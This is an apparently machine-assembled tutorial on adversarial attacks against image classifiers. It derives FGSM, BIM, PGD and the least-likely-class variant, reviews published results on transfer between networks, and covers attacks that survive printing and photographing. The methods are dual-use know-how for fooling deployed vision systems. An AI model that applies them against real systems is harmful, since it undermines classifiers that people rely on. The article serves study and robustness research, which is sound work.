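# Iterative gradient attacks on image classifiers and their transfer to other models

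## Small image changes that mislead classifiers

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the original content. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, correctly labelled as a panda. They changed its colour values by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

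Iterative gradient attacks create misleading images by making a small calculated change many times over. They are all based on one short calculation of how a classifier's error changes with its input. The attacker needs access to the inner workings of a classifier, but not necessarily the one under attack, because an image made against one network sometimes misleads others, even those with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because it removes the need for access to the system under attack, and it also raises the question of what separately trained models have in common.

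### The loss and its two gradients

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three colour values at each pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list x of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files store these numbers on a scale from 0 to 255, and most software divides them by 255 first. The classifier is a function that turns the list into one score per class, z₁ to z_K. For ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many of the experiments in this field, K is usually 1,000. The scores, also known as logits, can take any value, and the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

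$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest p_k is the predicted label.

Training requires a single number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(θ, x, y) = −log p_y, where θ is the network's weights, x is the image, y is the correct class, and p_y is the probability the network gives that class. The loss is about 0.11 when p_y is 0.9 and 2.3 when p_y is 0.1, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

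During training, the images stay fixed and the weights vary. The training algorithm computes the gradient of J with respect to θ, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and then moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates the same function with respect to the image. The result, ∇ₓJ, is the input gradient. It has one entry for each of the 150,528 pixel values, and the chain rule shows what goes into it:

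$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \left(p_k - [k = y]\right)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The bracket equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. So a change to pixel value i raises the loss if it lowers the score of the correct class or raises the scores of other classes, and the other classes to which the network already assigns high probability have the most weight. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training, also computes the input gradient, using one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

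### The fast gradient sign method

The attacker wants a high loss on an image that still looks like the original. The standard way to write this down is as a maximisation with a limit on every pixel value:

$$\max_{x'} \; J(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i$$

The altered image x' must also stay within the valid range of pixel values. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Some papers give it in steps on the 0 to 255 scale and others as a fraction of that scale, so ε = 8 and ε = 8/255 describe the same limit. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of transfer attacks, set ε to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

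Goodfellow and colleagues based their per-pixel limit on the precision of 8-bit images. These images discard anything finer than one step of the scale, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. Limits of 8 or 16 steps go well beyond this argument and rest on the looser one that people still recognise the content. The limit is a fairly crude measure of visibility, because it treats brightening a whole photograph evenly by eight steps the same as adding a fine pattern of plus and minus eight.

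To solve the problem exactly one would have to search a space of 150,528 dimensions over a very complicated function. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the function with its tangent at the original image. Write g for the input gradient and δ for the change to the image. For small δ,

$$J(x + \delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The sum has no term that involves two pixel values at once, and the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. For pixel value i the task is to make g_i δ_i as large as possible with δ_i between −ε and ε. If g_i is positive the best choice is +ε; if it is negative, −ε. Hence

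$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

and the predicted gain in loss is ε Σ|g_i|. No other permitted change does better on the linearised loss, since no single term can exceed ε|g_i|.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient entries, so a pixel value that hardly affects the loss gets the same full change as one that affects it strongly. This suits a per-pixel limit because changing one pixel value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so each should go to its limit. If the attacker must instead keep the Euclidean length of δ small, a larger change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the others, and the best change is proportional to the gradient. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the documentation of a widely used attack library, prints the FGSM formula without the sign function. Taken literally, that version would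 break the per-pixel limit wherever a gradient entry is larger than one in absolute value.

The attack so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen class t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a targeted version with only two changes. It uses t in place of the correct class in the loss, and it subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for t, so x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)).

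### A linear score with 150,528 inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. For example, suppose the score of the correct class is s(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b, with one weight for each of the 150,528 pixel values, and every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. Let ε be 8/255, or about 0.0314 on the scale from 0 to 1.

One pixel value, moved as far as the budget allows, shifts the score by 0.0314 × 0.001, or about 0.00003, which is nothing. If the attacker moves every pixel value against the sign of its own weight, though, all the shifts point the same way and add up:

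0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. The individual shifts are just as large as before, but about half of them cancel the other half. The sum of n random terms of equal size is typically √n times one term, so the score typically moves by

0.0314 × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.012

The aligned change shifts the score about 388 (√150,528) times as much as a typical random change. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class in a two-class problem and the classifier starts out 90% confident in that class, the aligned change cuts the probability of that class to about 7%. The random change typically shifts it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

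The effect therefore comes mostly from the number of inputs. The ratio of √n doesn't depend on ε or on the weights being exactly 0.001, and a similar result holds for linear classifiers more generally. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that a linear classifier tolerates a larger change in a random direction than in the worst direction, by a factor that grows as the square root of the dimension. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) computed a factor of at least 15 for an artificial task with 2,500 inputs. The absolute figure of 4.7 is less general because it depends on weights keeping the same average size as images get larger. If the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows, the aligned shift grows more slowly, or not at all.

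FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM at ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 64 of 255 steps) raised the error rate to 99%. They justify this ε on the ground that the digits are nearly pure black and white. The same attack gave a maxout network, a nonlinear neural network, an error rate of 89.4% on the ten digits of MNIST, the standard collection of 28 × 28 handwritten digits. They also trained a maxout network on digits with random noise of ±ε at every pixel, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of the FGSM images. Training on FGSM images reduced this to 17.9%. One would expect this difference if random noise almost never comes near the direction that causes the errors.

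Deep networks are not linear, so the linear approximation is accurate only close to the original image. As the pixel values change, units inside the network switch on and off and the gradient changes, so a direction that raised the loss at first may stop raising it partway. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a measurement in which the error rate on ImageNet under FGSM stays between about 63% and 69% as ε goes from 2 to 32. The linear formula predicts a gain in loss sixteen times larger at ε = 32 than at ε = 2. The comparison is loose because loss and error rate are different quantities, but the error rate could have risen well above 69% and did not. The basic iterative method (BIM) addresses this problem by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

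Pixel values already at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction, so part of the calculated change may be lost. Increasing the loss also does not necessarily cause a misclassification, which occurs only when another class scores higher than the correct one.

### Access, surrogates and transfer

Everything above assumes that the attacker can compute the input gradient of the model under attack. This is the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it more broadly, so that the attacker also knows the training data. NIST says the reason to study this setting is to test a system against the worst case.

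The term "black-box" is used less consistently. NIST applies it to attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, who may still send it inputs and see its predictions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it by that ability to observe outputs. Work on transfer usually uses the term more strictly. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026), a black-box attacker has no access to the target's weights, gradients or predictions while making the image, and sends the target nothing until the image is finished.

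An attacker without access to the target model's weights can use a surrogate model, either downloaded or trained for the purpose. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate, uses them to make an adversarial example, and submits it to the target. If the target mislabels the example, it has transferred. The success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target mislabels. Images made on model A may mislead model B much more often than images made on B mislead A.

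*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and was the first to report transfer between deep networks. Unlike the later FGSM, its attack fixes a wrong label in advance and searches for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that produces it. The search uses a general-purpose optimisation routine (L-BFGS) and keeps pixel values in range. It was slow, but it found a barely visible change for every image tested.

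Szegedy and colleagues tested whether changes fitted this closely to one network mislead it only because of accidents in its training. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained two small networks of the same design, A and B, on one half each. They then altered the test digits until A mislabelled every one, and gave the altered digits to B.

| Change to the test digits | Size of the change | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
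| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Attack on A | 0.062 | 100% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Attack on A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 43% |

The size is the typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. At the smallest size that misleads A, the changes have a small but real effect on B. In the last row, the same changes are enlarged to about 0.1, and B mislabels 43% of the digits, while random noise of that size has almost no effect on it. Enlarged changes made on B mislead A less often, on 27% of the digits.

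Szegedy and colleagues were one of two groups that independently arrived at gradient-based attacks in 2013, according to NIST's history, which traces early instances of evasion to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed by attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. The other group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, described their attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online version 2017). They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, built from support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and small neural networks. Attacks made on surrogates trained on only 100 files evaded the real detectors nearly as often as attacks made with full knowledge of them. The surrogates learned from labels supplied by the target, so this was not strictly a query-free attack, but Biggio and colleagues add that the true labels gave similar results. They also argued that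 an attacker should go well past the point where the label flips, because a slight shift of the detector's threshold can easily stop an example that only just crosses it. The jump from 5.9% to 43% in the table is consistent with that advice.

The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which required little enough computation to produce adversarial examples in bulk. They also proposed that these examples transfer between networks because different networks share near-linear behaviour.

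### Two traps in success rates

A success rate looks like a simple percentage, but two choices behind it can change what it means.

An attack's raw success rate includes mistakes the classifier would have made on the unaltered images. In early MNIST experiments, Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits on several models, including a linear classifier that they had deliberately weakened with very strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights. This classifier mislabelled 21.2% of the original digits and 21.1% of the same digits after they were altered to mislead a network with two hidden layers. The 21.1% success rate could be mistaken for moderate transfer, but the attack did not increase the classifier's error rate.

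Mamede and colleagues avoid this by counting only the images that the target labelled correctly before the attack. However, each target then has its own set of images, and a weak target may be left with mainly easy ones. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a stricter rule for its transfer rate, counting an image only if the surrogate and the target both labelled the original correctly and the attack then misled the surrogate. The paper argues that without these conditions, the rate mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate.

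The stricter rule, which drops every image that failed to mislead the surrogate, is better for testing whether two models share a weakness. It is less suited to estimating security, because an attacker gains from a mislabelled image whether or not it also misled the surrogate. The choice of rule can also change comparisons between attacks considerably. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FGSM misled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 49.2% of the images, against 99.6% for BIM, so the stricter rule would discard about half of the FGSM images and almost none of the BIM images.

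Their own formula divides by all adversarial images, including any whose originals the model already mislabelled. This may explain why three attacks have similar success rates on one of their targets, an adversarially trained model (one trained on adversarial examples to resist them). FGSM scores 40.0%, BIM scores 39.7%, and an attack that does far better than BIM on ordinary targets scores 40.6%. We would expect such similar rates if the model mislabelled many of the images before they were altered, but these figures alone can't show whether it did.

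Averages can also mislead. Benchmarks often test one batch of adversarial images on several models and report the mean, which includes a white-box result if the surrogate is one of those models. Wang and colleagues' table covers thirteen models, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. Across all thirteen, FGSM averages 30.3% and BIM 27.7%. Without ResNet-50, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. The gap grows from under 3 points to 7 because the white-box result had contributed more than a quarter of BIM's average. Mamede and colleagues, who tested every pairing of 60 deepfake detectors, separated the 60 cases in which surrogate and target were the same model from the 3,540 in which they differed.

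## The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the basic iterative method, BIM, which many later papers call I-FGSM. The attacker needs an image x with correct class y, a network with known weights, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from the unaltered image.
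2. Run the network forward and backward on the current image to get the input gradient at that image.
3. Add α to every pixel value whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract α from every pixel value whose entry is negative.
4. Pull back any pixel value that is now more than ε from its original value, or that lies below 0 or above 255.
5. Go back to line 2 until the steps run out. The last image is the adversarial example.

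In symbols, with x⁽ⁿ⁾ for the image after n steps and x⁽⁰⁾ = x,

$$x^{(n+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x^{(n)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(n)}, y)\right)\right\}$$

The clip in line 4 treats each pixel value separately. If a step has moved pixel value i to v, the clip returns

$$\min\{255,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; v\}\}$$

The inner maximum enforces the lower limits, and the outer minimum enforces the upper ones. At every step, x_i is the original pixel value. If the limits were set around the previous image instead, the steps could move the image far outside the budget.

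Each step uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason as FGSM, and the sign also keeps the step length constant. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, every p_k − [k = y] in the gradient formula is close to zero, so the gradient is tiny, and a step proportional to it would hardly change the image. The signs are the same however small the gradient is. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) suggests that discarding the gradient's magnitudes may be a weakness, but notes that sign-based steps remain the usual choice under a per-pixel limit.

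### Two pixel values over five steps

A made-up loss with two inputs shows why it helps to recompute the gradient. Suppose the two pixel values start at 120 and 200, and changing them by a and b raises the loss by 1.5a + 2.5b − ab. The product ab is an interaction between the two pixel values, which FGSM's linear approximation leaves out. The gradient is (1.5 − b, 2.5 − a), so each entry depends on how far the other value has moved. With ε = 4 and α = 1, five steps of BIM go like this:

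| Step | Gradient before the step | First value | Second value | Total gain in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 120 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, 2.5) | 121 | 201 | 3 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | 122 | 202 | 4 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 121 | 203 | 6 |
| 4 | (−1.5, 1.5) | 120 | 204 | 10 |
| 5 | (−2.5, 2.5) | 119 | 204 (205 before the clip) | 12.5 |

FGSM uses only the first gradient, in which both entries are positive, so it moves the values to 124 and 204. The linear formula predicts a gain of 4 × (1.5 + 2.5) = 16, but the actual gain is 6 + 10 − 16 = 0.

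BIM makes the same first two moves, but by step 3 the second value is so high that raising the first lowers the loss, so BIM starts lowering the first. The first value ends one step from where it started, well inside its limit. The largest gain within the budget is 20, when the two values are 116 and 204, and BIM would reach it with three more steps.

If the second value instead starts at 253, its budget would allow anything from 249 to 257, but the image format stops at 255. The value reaches 255 at step 2. Steps 3, 4 and 5 each push it to 256, and the clip returns it to 255. The first value follows the same path as before, and the total gain is only 5.5. The second value could still move down if its gradient entry turned negative.

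### Step size and number of steps

Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record, and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this rule of thumb to let the image reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. A pixel value needs ε steps to reach the edge of its range, so the rule allows a few extra. At ε = 16 the attack needs 20 forward and backward passes, compared with one for FGSM.

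Later papers often fix the number of steps T and set α = ε/T. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used ten steps at ε = 16, so α = 1.6. Ten steps of 1.6 can't move a pixel value by more than 16, so clipping to the ε limits has no effect. Clipping at 0 and 255 still matters. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) also uses α = ε/T, but its formula clips only to the ε limits. Taken literally, it could move a pixel value from 253 to 269.

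The two conventions aren't quite equivalent. With α = ε/T, a pixel value can change by the full ε only if its gradient entry keeps the same sign at all T steps. If ε = 16 and T = 10, one step in the opposite direction leaves the total change at 12.8. The original rule takes 20 steps of size 1 for the same ε, so a pixel value that moves in the wrong direction on the first two steps has just enough steps left to get from −2 to +16. Steps of 1.6 also produce fractional pixel values, which an attacker has to round before saving the image as an 8-bit file.

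BIM can fool the network that supplies the gradients almost every time. Dong and colleagues ran it on four ImageNet networks, where it succeeded 98.6% to 100% of the time, compared with 55.3% to 72.9% for FGSM. This high success rate does not carry over well to other models.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had earlier reported much lower error rates, of 73% to 79%, in their follow-up paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), where they applied BIM with the original settings to four networks at ε = 16. The published settings don't explain the gap. Kurakin and colleagues took twice as many steps as Dong, and two of their networks had the same design, Inception v3, as one of Dong's. Their error rates also include images that the network mislabelled before the attack, which should have raised them. Where the attack failed, it seems to have had almost no effect. In another of their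 tests, an Inception v3 network still gave the correct label to 25.9% of the BIM images, and the correct label was among its top five for only 28.8%. If the attack had fallen only slightly short, one would expect the correct class to rank second or third for many more images.

In the original paper, Kurakin and colleagues tested budgets from ε = 2 to 128 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. BIM did better than FGSM below about ε = 48 but stopped improving above it. FGSM reduced accuracy to almost zero at ε = 128, a budget at which people couldn't recognise the images either.

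### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general method for minimising a function within a permitted region. It takes a gradient step and, if the step lands outside the region, moves to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that multi-step FGSM is essentially PGD applied to −J, the negative of the loss, since minimising −J maximises J. BIM's clip performs the projection because the permitted region is a box, with separate limits for each pixel value, and clipping each coordinate separately gives the nearest point in a box.

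An attack called PGD usually differs from BIM in where it starts. BIM starts at the clean image, whereas Mądry and colleagues started at a uniformly random point within ε of it. They repeated the attack from many such points to find out whether the result depended on the start, with 100,000 restarts per image for five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The final loss values for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box. So very many different perturbations seem to work about equally well against a given network, and a single run will usually find a decent one.

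A random start helps more against some adversarially trained models. Training on one-step attacks can leave a model with misleading gradients close to the clean image, which is called gradient masking. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues on an adversarially trained Inception v3, in which one random step followed by one gradient-sign step caused misclassifications more often than two steps of BIM.

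The starting point also affects the step size. With a random start, a pixel value can begin at one edge of its allowed range and must then move 2ε to reach the other. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore used 40 steps of ε/40 without a random start and 40 steps of 2ε/40 with one. The second case needs the ε-clip again.

The names BIM and PGD are not used consistently. The CleverHans library implements them as separate attacks with the same main parameters, plus an option in PGD for a random start. With that option off, the two should do the same thing. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses PGD to name a family of attacks whose simplest member starts at zero perturbation and has a constant step size, which is BIM. The same paper notes that reliably estimating a model's robustness may require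 a limit of thousands of steps, far more than the ten or twenty in the experiments above.

### The least-likely-class variant

ImageNet contains many classes that resemble each other, including several breeds of sled dog. An untargeted attack can succeed by turning one breed into another, which isn't a very interesting mistake. Kurakin and colleagues wanted worse ones, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane, so they also introduced a targeted version of BIM. The chosen class t is the one to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image, and the update is

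$$x^{(n+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x^{(n)} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(n)}, t)\right)\right\}$$

Using the loss for t and changing the sign to minus makes BIM targeted, just as it does FGSM. The step size, the number of steps and the clip stay the same, and any other class could be used as t.

Although the variant has a harder goal than BIM, it produced error rates of 99% to 100% in the follow-up paper by Kurakin and colleagues, compared with 73% to 79% for BIM on the same four networks. These figures count every wrong label as a success, so they don't show how often the network chose t.

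### Printing and photographing the images

An attacker who can send a file directly to a classifier controls every pixel value, but loses that control when the classifier gets its images from a camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work after they are printed and photographed. They made the examples using a pre-trained Inception v3 network, then gave the photographs to the same network.

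They put pairs of clean and adversarial images on each page, with QR codes in the corners, and printed the pages on an office printer at 600 dots per inch. They then photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. They deliberately left the angle, distance and lighting otherwise uncontrolled, because this variation might spoil a perturbation that depended on exact pixel values. Software located the QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each image at its original size. They discarded any photograph in which the software missed a code, typically losing 3% to 6% of the images.

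Each condition combined one of three attacks with a budget of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and used 102 images. The average case used randomly chosen images. The prefiltered case used only images that the network labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack. The correct class had to be missing from the network's top five guesses, and the top guess had to have a probability of at least 0.8. This case represents an attacker who tries the attack on many images and prints only the best results.

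Their measure is the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working after a transformation T, here printing and photographing. Let C(x, y) be 1 if the network labels image x correctly as y and 0 if not. For images x₁ to x_m, with correct classes y_k and adversarial versions x'_k,

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x_k, y_k)\,\left(1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\right)\,C(T(x'_k), y_k)}{\sum_k C(x_k, y_k)\,\left(1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\right)}$$

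The destruction rate covers the images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. It is the fraction of those images that the network labelled correctly again in the photograph. The table gives the rates for the network's top guess.

| Attack | ε | Average case | Prefiltered case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| FGSM | 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% |
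| FGSM | 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| FGSM | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| BIM | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| BIM | 8 | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| BIM | 4 | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| BIM | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least likely class | 8 | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Photographing the adversarial images reversed the order of the attacks by strength. For the random images at ε = 16, the network's accuracy on the original files was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under BIM and 1.0% under the least-likely-class attack. On the photographs it was 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%. Photographing also lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images, so the fair baseline is photographs of the clean versions. Relative to that baseline, FGSM lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, BIM by 24 and the least-likely-class attack by 11.

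Prefiltering helped FGSM but, unexpectedly, hurt both iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", many small changes that work only in a precise combination, and that these do not survive being photographed. The two-pixel example is a simple case, because lowering the first value helps only when the second is high enough.

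Their tests with artificial transformations fit this interpretation. On 1,000 images at ε = 16, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples. Blur and compression damage the pattern of differences between neighbouring pixels, which changes in brightness or contrast leave largely intact.

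At least two other factors are involved, however. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, whereas BIM moves some by less, so a BIM perturbation may be weaker even before printing. Prefiltering also selected different images for each attack. In photographs of the clean prefiltered images at ε = 16, the network correctly classified 81.8% of the FGSM set and 93.3% of the BIM set. The FGSM set therefore had more images that were hard to recognise in any photograph, and if the network gets such an image wrong because of the camera, the formula still counts the attack as having survived. This difference of under 12 points probably explains some of the gap between 5.1% and 60.0%, but it can't explain all of it. Small differences in the table mean little, because each condition has only about a hundred images and the average-case denominators are smaller still.

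Whether the perturbations survive printing also depends on the set-up. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated this kind of test with a colour laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. Printing destroyed the plain FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the classifier labelled the images correctly. The attacks worked on paper once they computed their loss from the classifier's predictions on the photographed images, in many cases reducing the classifier's accuracy to zero. However, these versions worked poorly as digital files.

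The main experiment by Kurakin and colleagues was a white-box test of whether perturbations survive an image transformation. The same network supplied the gradients and labelled the photographs, so the destruction rates don't measure transfer between models. The only black-box part was a demonstration with a phone app, the TensorFlow Camera Demo, which ran a different model. Shown printed images, the app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the adversarial versions. They reported no success rate for the app.

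## Why repeated steps can transfer worse than one step

BIM misleads the surrogate, the network that supplies its gradients, more reliably than FGSM does, but in several early experiments BIM's images misled other networks less often. The usual explanation is that BIM overfits to the surrogate.

### Fitting an image to one network

Suppose an attacker runs BIM on a surrogate A and saves the image after every step. The attack overfits to A between step s and a later step t if A's loss rises on average over many images (J_A(x⁽ᵗ⁾) > J_A(x⁽ˢ⁾)) while the success rate on other models stays the same or falls. The definition uses A's loss because the attack's success rate on A soon gets close to 100% and then has little room to rise.

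A network overfits when its weights fit the training images so closely that it makes more errors on new images. BIM fits pixel values to one network, and overfitting shows up as failures to fool other networks. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data. By this comparison, an attack on a single surrogate has a training set of one. Attacks can overfit to a surrogate even if it labels new photographs very well.

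The argument that BIM does this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Around any given image, separately trained models have losses of roughly the same broad shape, but the fine detail differs from model to model.
2. An attack that keeps taking the locally best small step gets much of its gain from the surrogate's fine detail.
3. So the later steps add changes that work on the surrogate but not on other models.

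FGSM should be less affected by small bumps in the surrogate's loss near the original image, because it computes one gradient and moves past them in a single step of size ε. Dong and colleagues say that FGSM underfits because its linear approximation is inaccurate over such a distance, which makes it weak even on the surrogate. They say that BIM overfits by reaching poor local maxima, which they connect with "holes", small regions near the image where one model misclassifies and others do not.

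### The first transfer measurements

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. They used each network to alter 1,000 randomly chosen images at ε = 16, then tested the altered images on the other three. Their transfer rate counts only images that the surrogate labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They also reported the error rate on all the altered images. The last two columns below are averages over the twelve pairs of different networks.

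| Attack | Error rate of the surrogate | Transfer rate | Error rate of other networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 62–70% | 54% | 51% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 39% | 46% |
| Least likely class | 99–100% | 12% | 31% |

Attacks that work better on the surrogate tend to transfer worse to other models. Kurakin and colleagues offered overfitting as "one possible explanation" but did not study it further.

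FGSM leads BIM by 15 points in the transfer rate but by less than 5 points in the error rate. Selection probably explains part of the larger gap. For FGSM, the transfer rate is calculated only from images that a single step could flip on the surrogate, and those are likely to be easier to flip on any network. FGSM's lead in the error rate is larger if an error means that the correct class is missing from the top five guesses. The average error rates on other networks are then 26% for FGSM and 17% for BIM.

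The least-likely-class attack transfers poorly by either measure. It raised the error rate of other Inception v3 networks by only about nine percentage points, from about 22% on clean images. But it is also targeted, which may limit its transfer regardless of the number of steps.

Dong and colleagues avoided the selection problem by using 1,000 images that all their networks labelled correctly when clean. FGSM transferred better than BIM in ten of the twelve pairs of ordinary networks, with an average success rate of 28.6% against 24.2%. In both exceptions the target was Inception v3. They also varied the number of steps from one to ten with Inception v3 as the surrogate, and found that success on the other networks fell gradually. One step is the same as FGSM, so the ends of the curve are:

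| Model tested | One step | Ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% |

This looks like overfitting as defined above, but each point on the curve comes from a separate run. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, so the ten-step attack takes steps a tenth as long as the one-step attack's. Step size and the amount of the budget used therefore change along with the number of steps.

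### Budget lost when steps cancel

With α = ε/T, a pixel changes by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. BIM's perturbation is therefore usually smaller than FGSM's, which could by itself explain why BIM transfers worse, because smaller perturbations transfer less. Kurakin and colleagues found that raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that misled the surrogate by less than 1%, but increased the number that also misled the target by more than 20%. Dong and colleagues mention a larger perturbation, measured by Euclidean length, as another possible reason why momentum helps.

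An experiment by Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, shows what happens when BIM has steps to spare. They took five steps of size 5 at ε = 15, so a pixel value can move the wrong way once and still reach the edge. They used six ImageNet networks, two from each of three families, and 5,000 images that the networks labelled correctly. Averaged by family, the success rates are:

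| Surrogates | Targets | FGSM | BIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNets | The other five networks | 38.7% | 46.7% |
| DenseNets | The other five networks | 42.4% | 60.6% |
| VGGs | The other VGG | 60.4% | 90.9% |
| VGGs | ResNets and DenseNets | 21.4% | 16.6% |

BIM transferred better than FGSM in all twenty pairs with a ResNet or DenseNet surrogate. In Dong's experiment, which used ten steps of 1.6, BIM transferred worse than FGSM to every target when the surrogate was a ResNet. The two experiments used different networks, so step size may not be the only reason for the reversal, but the reversal is what one would expect if unused perturbation budget caused much of the earlier decline.

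Unused budget can't easily explain the VGG results, however. The BIM images that misled the other VGG about 91% of the time misled ResNets and DenseNets less often than FGSM images did. Perturbation size alone would not make the same images so much better than FGSM on one group of targets and worse on the other. The extra steps seem to have exploited something that the two VGGs have in common and the other networks lack. This is still overfitting, but to a family of networks instead of a single one, and it means that related models share some of the fine detail as well as the broad shape.

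### Noisy gradients

Wu and Zhu have an explanation of their own for poor transfer. They argue that the loss of a well-trained network is rough at small scales, so the input gradient at any one image is partly noise. If two accurate networks have similar losses overall but different local roughness, the noisy part of the surrogate's gradient will be of little use against the target. They tested this by averaging the gradient over many copies of the image with added random noise:

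$$G_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\left[\nabla_x J(x + \sigma \xi)\right]$$

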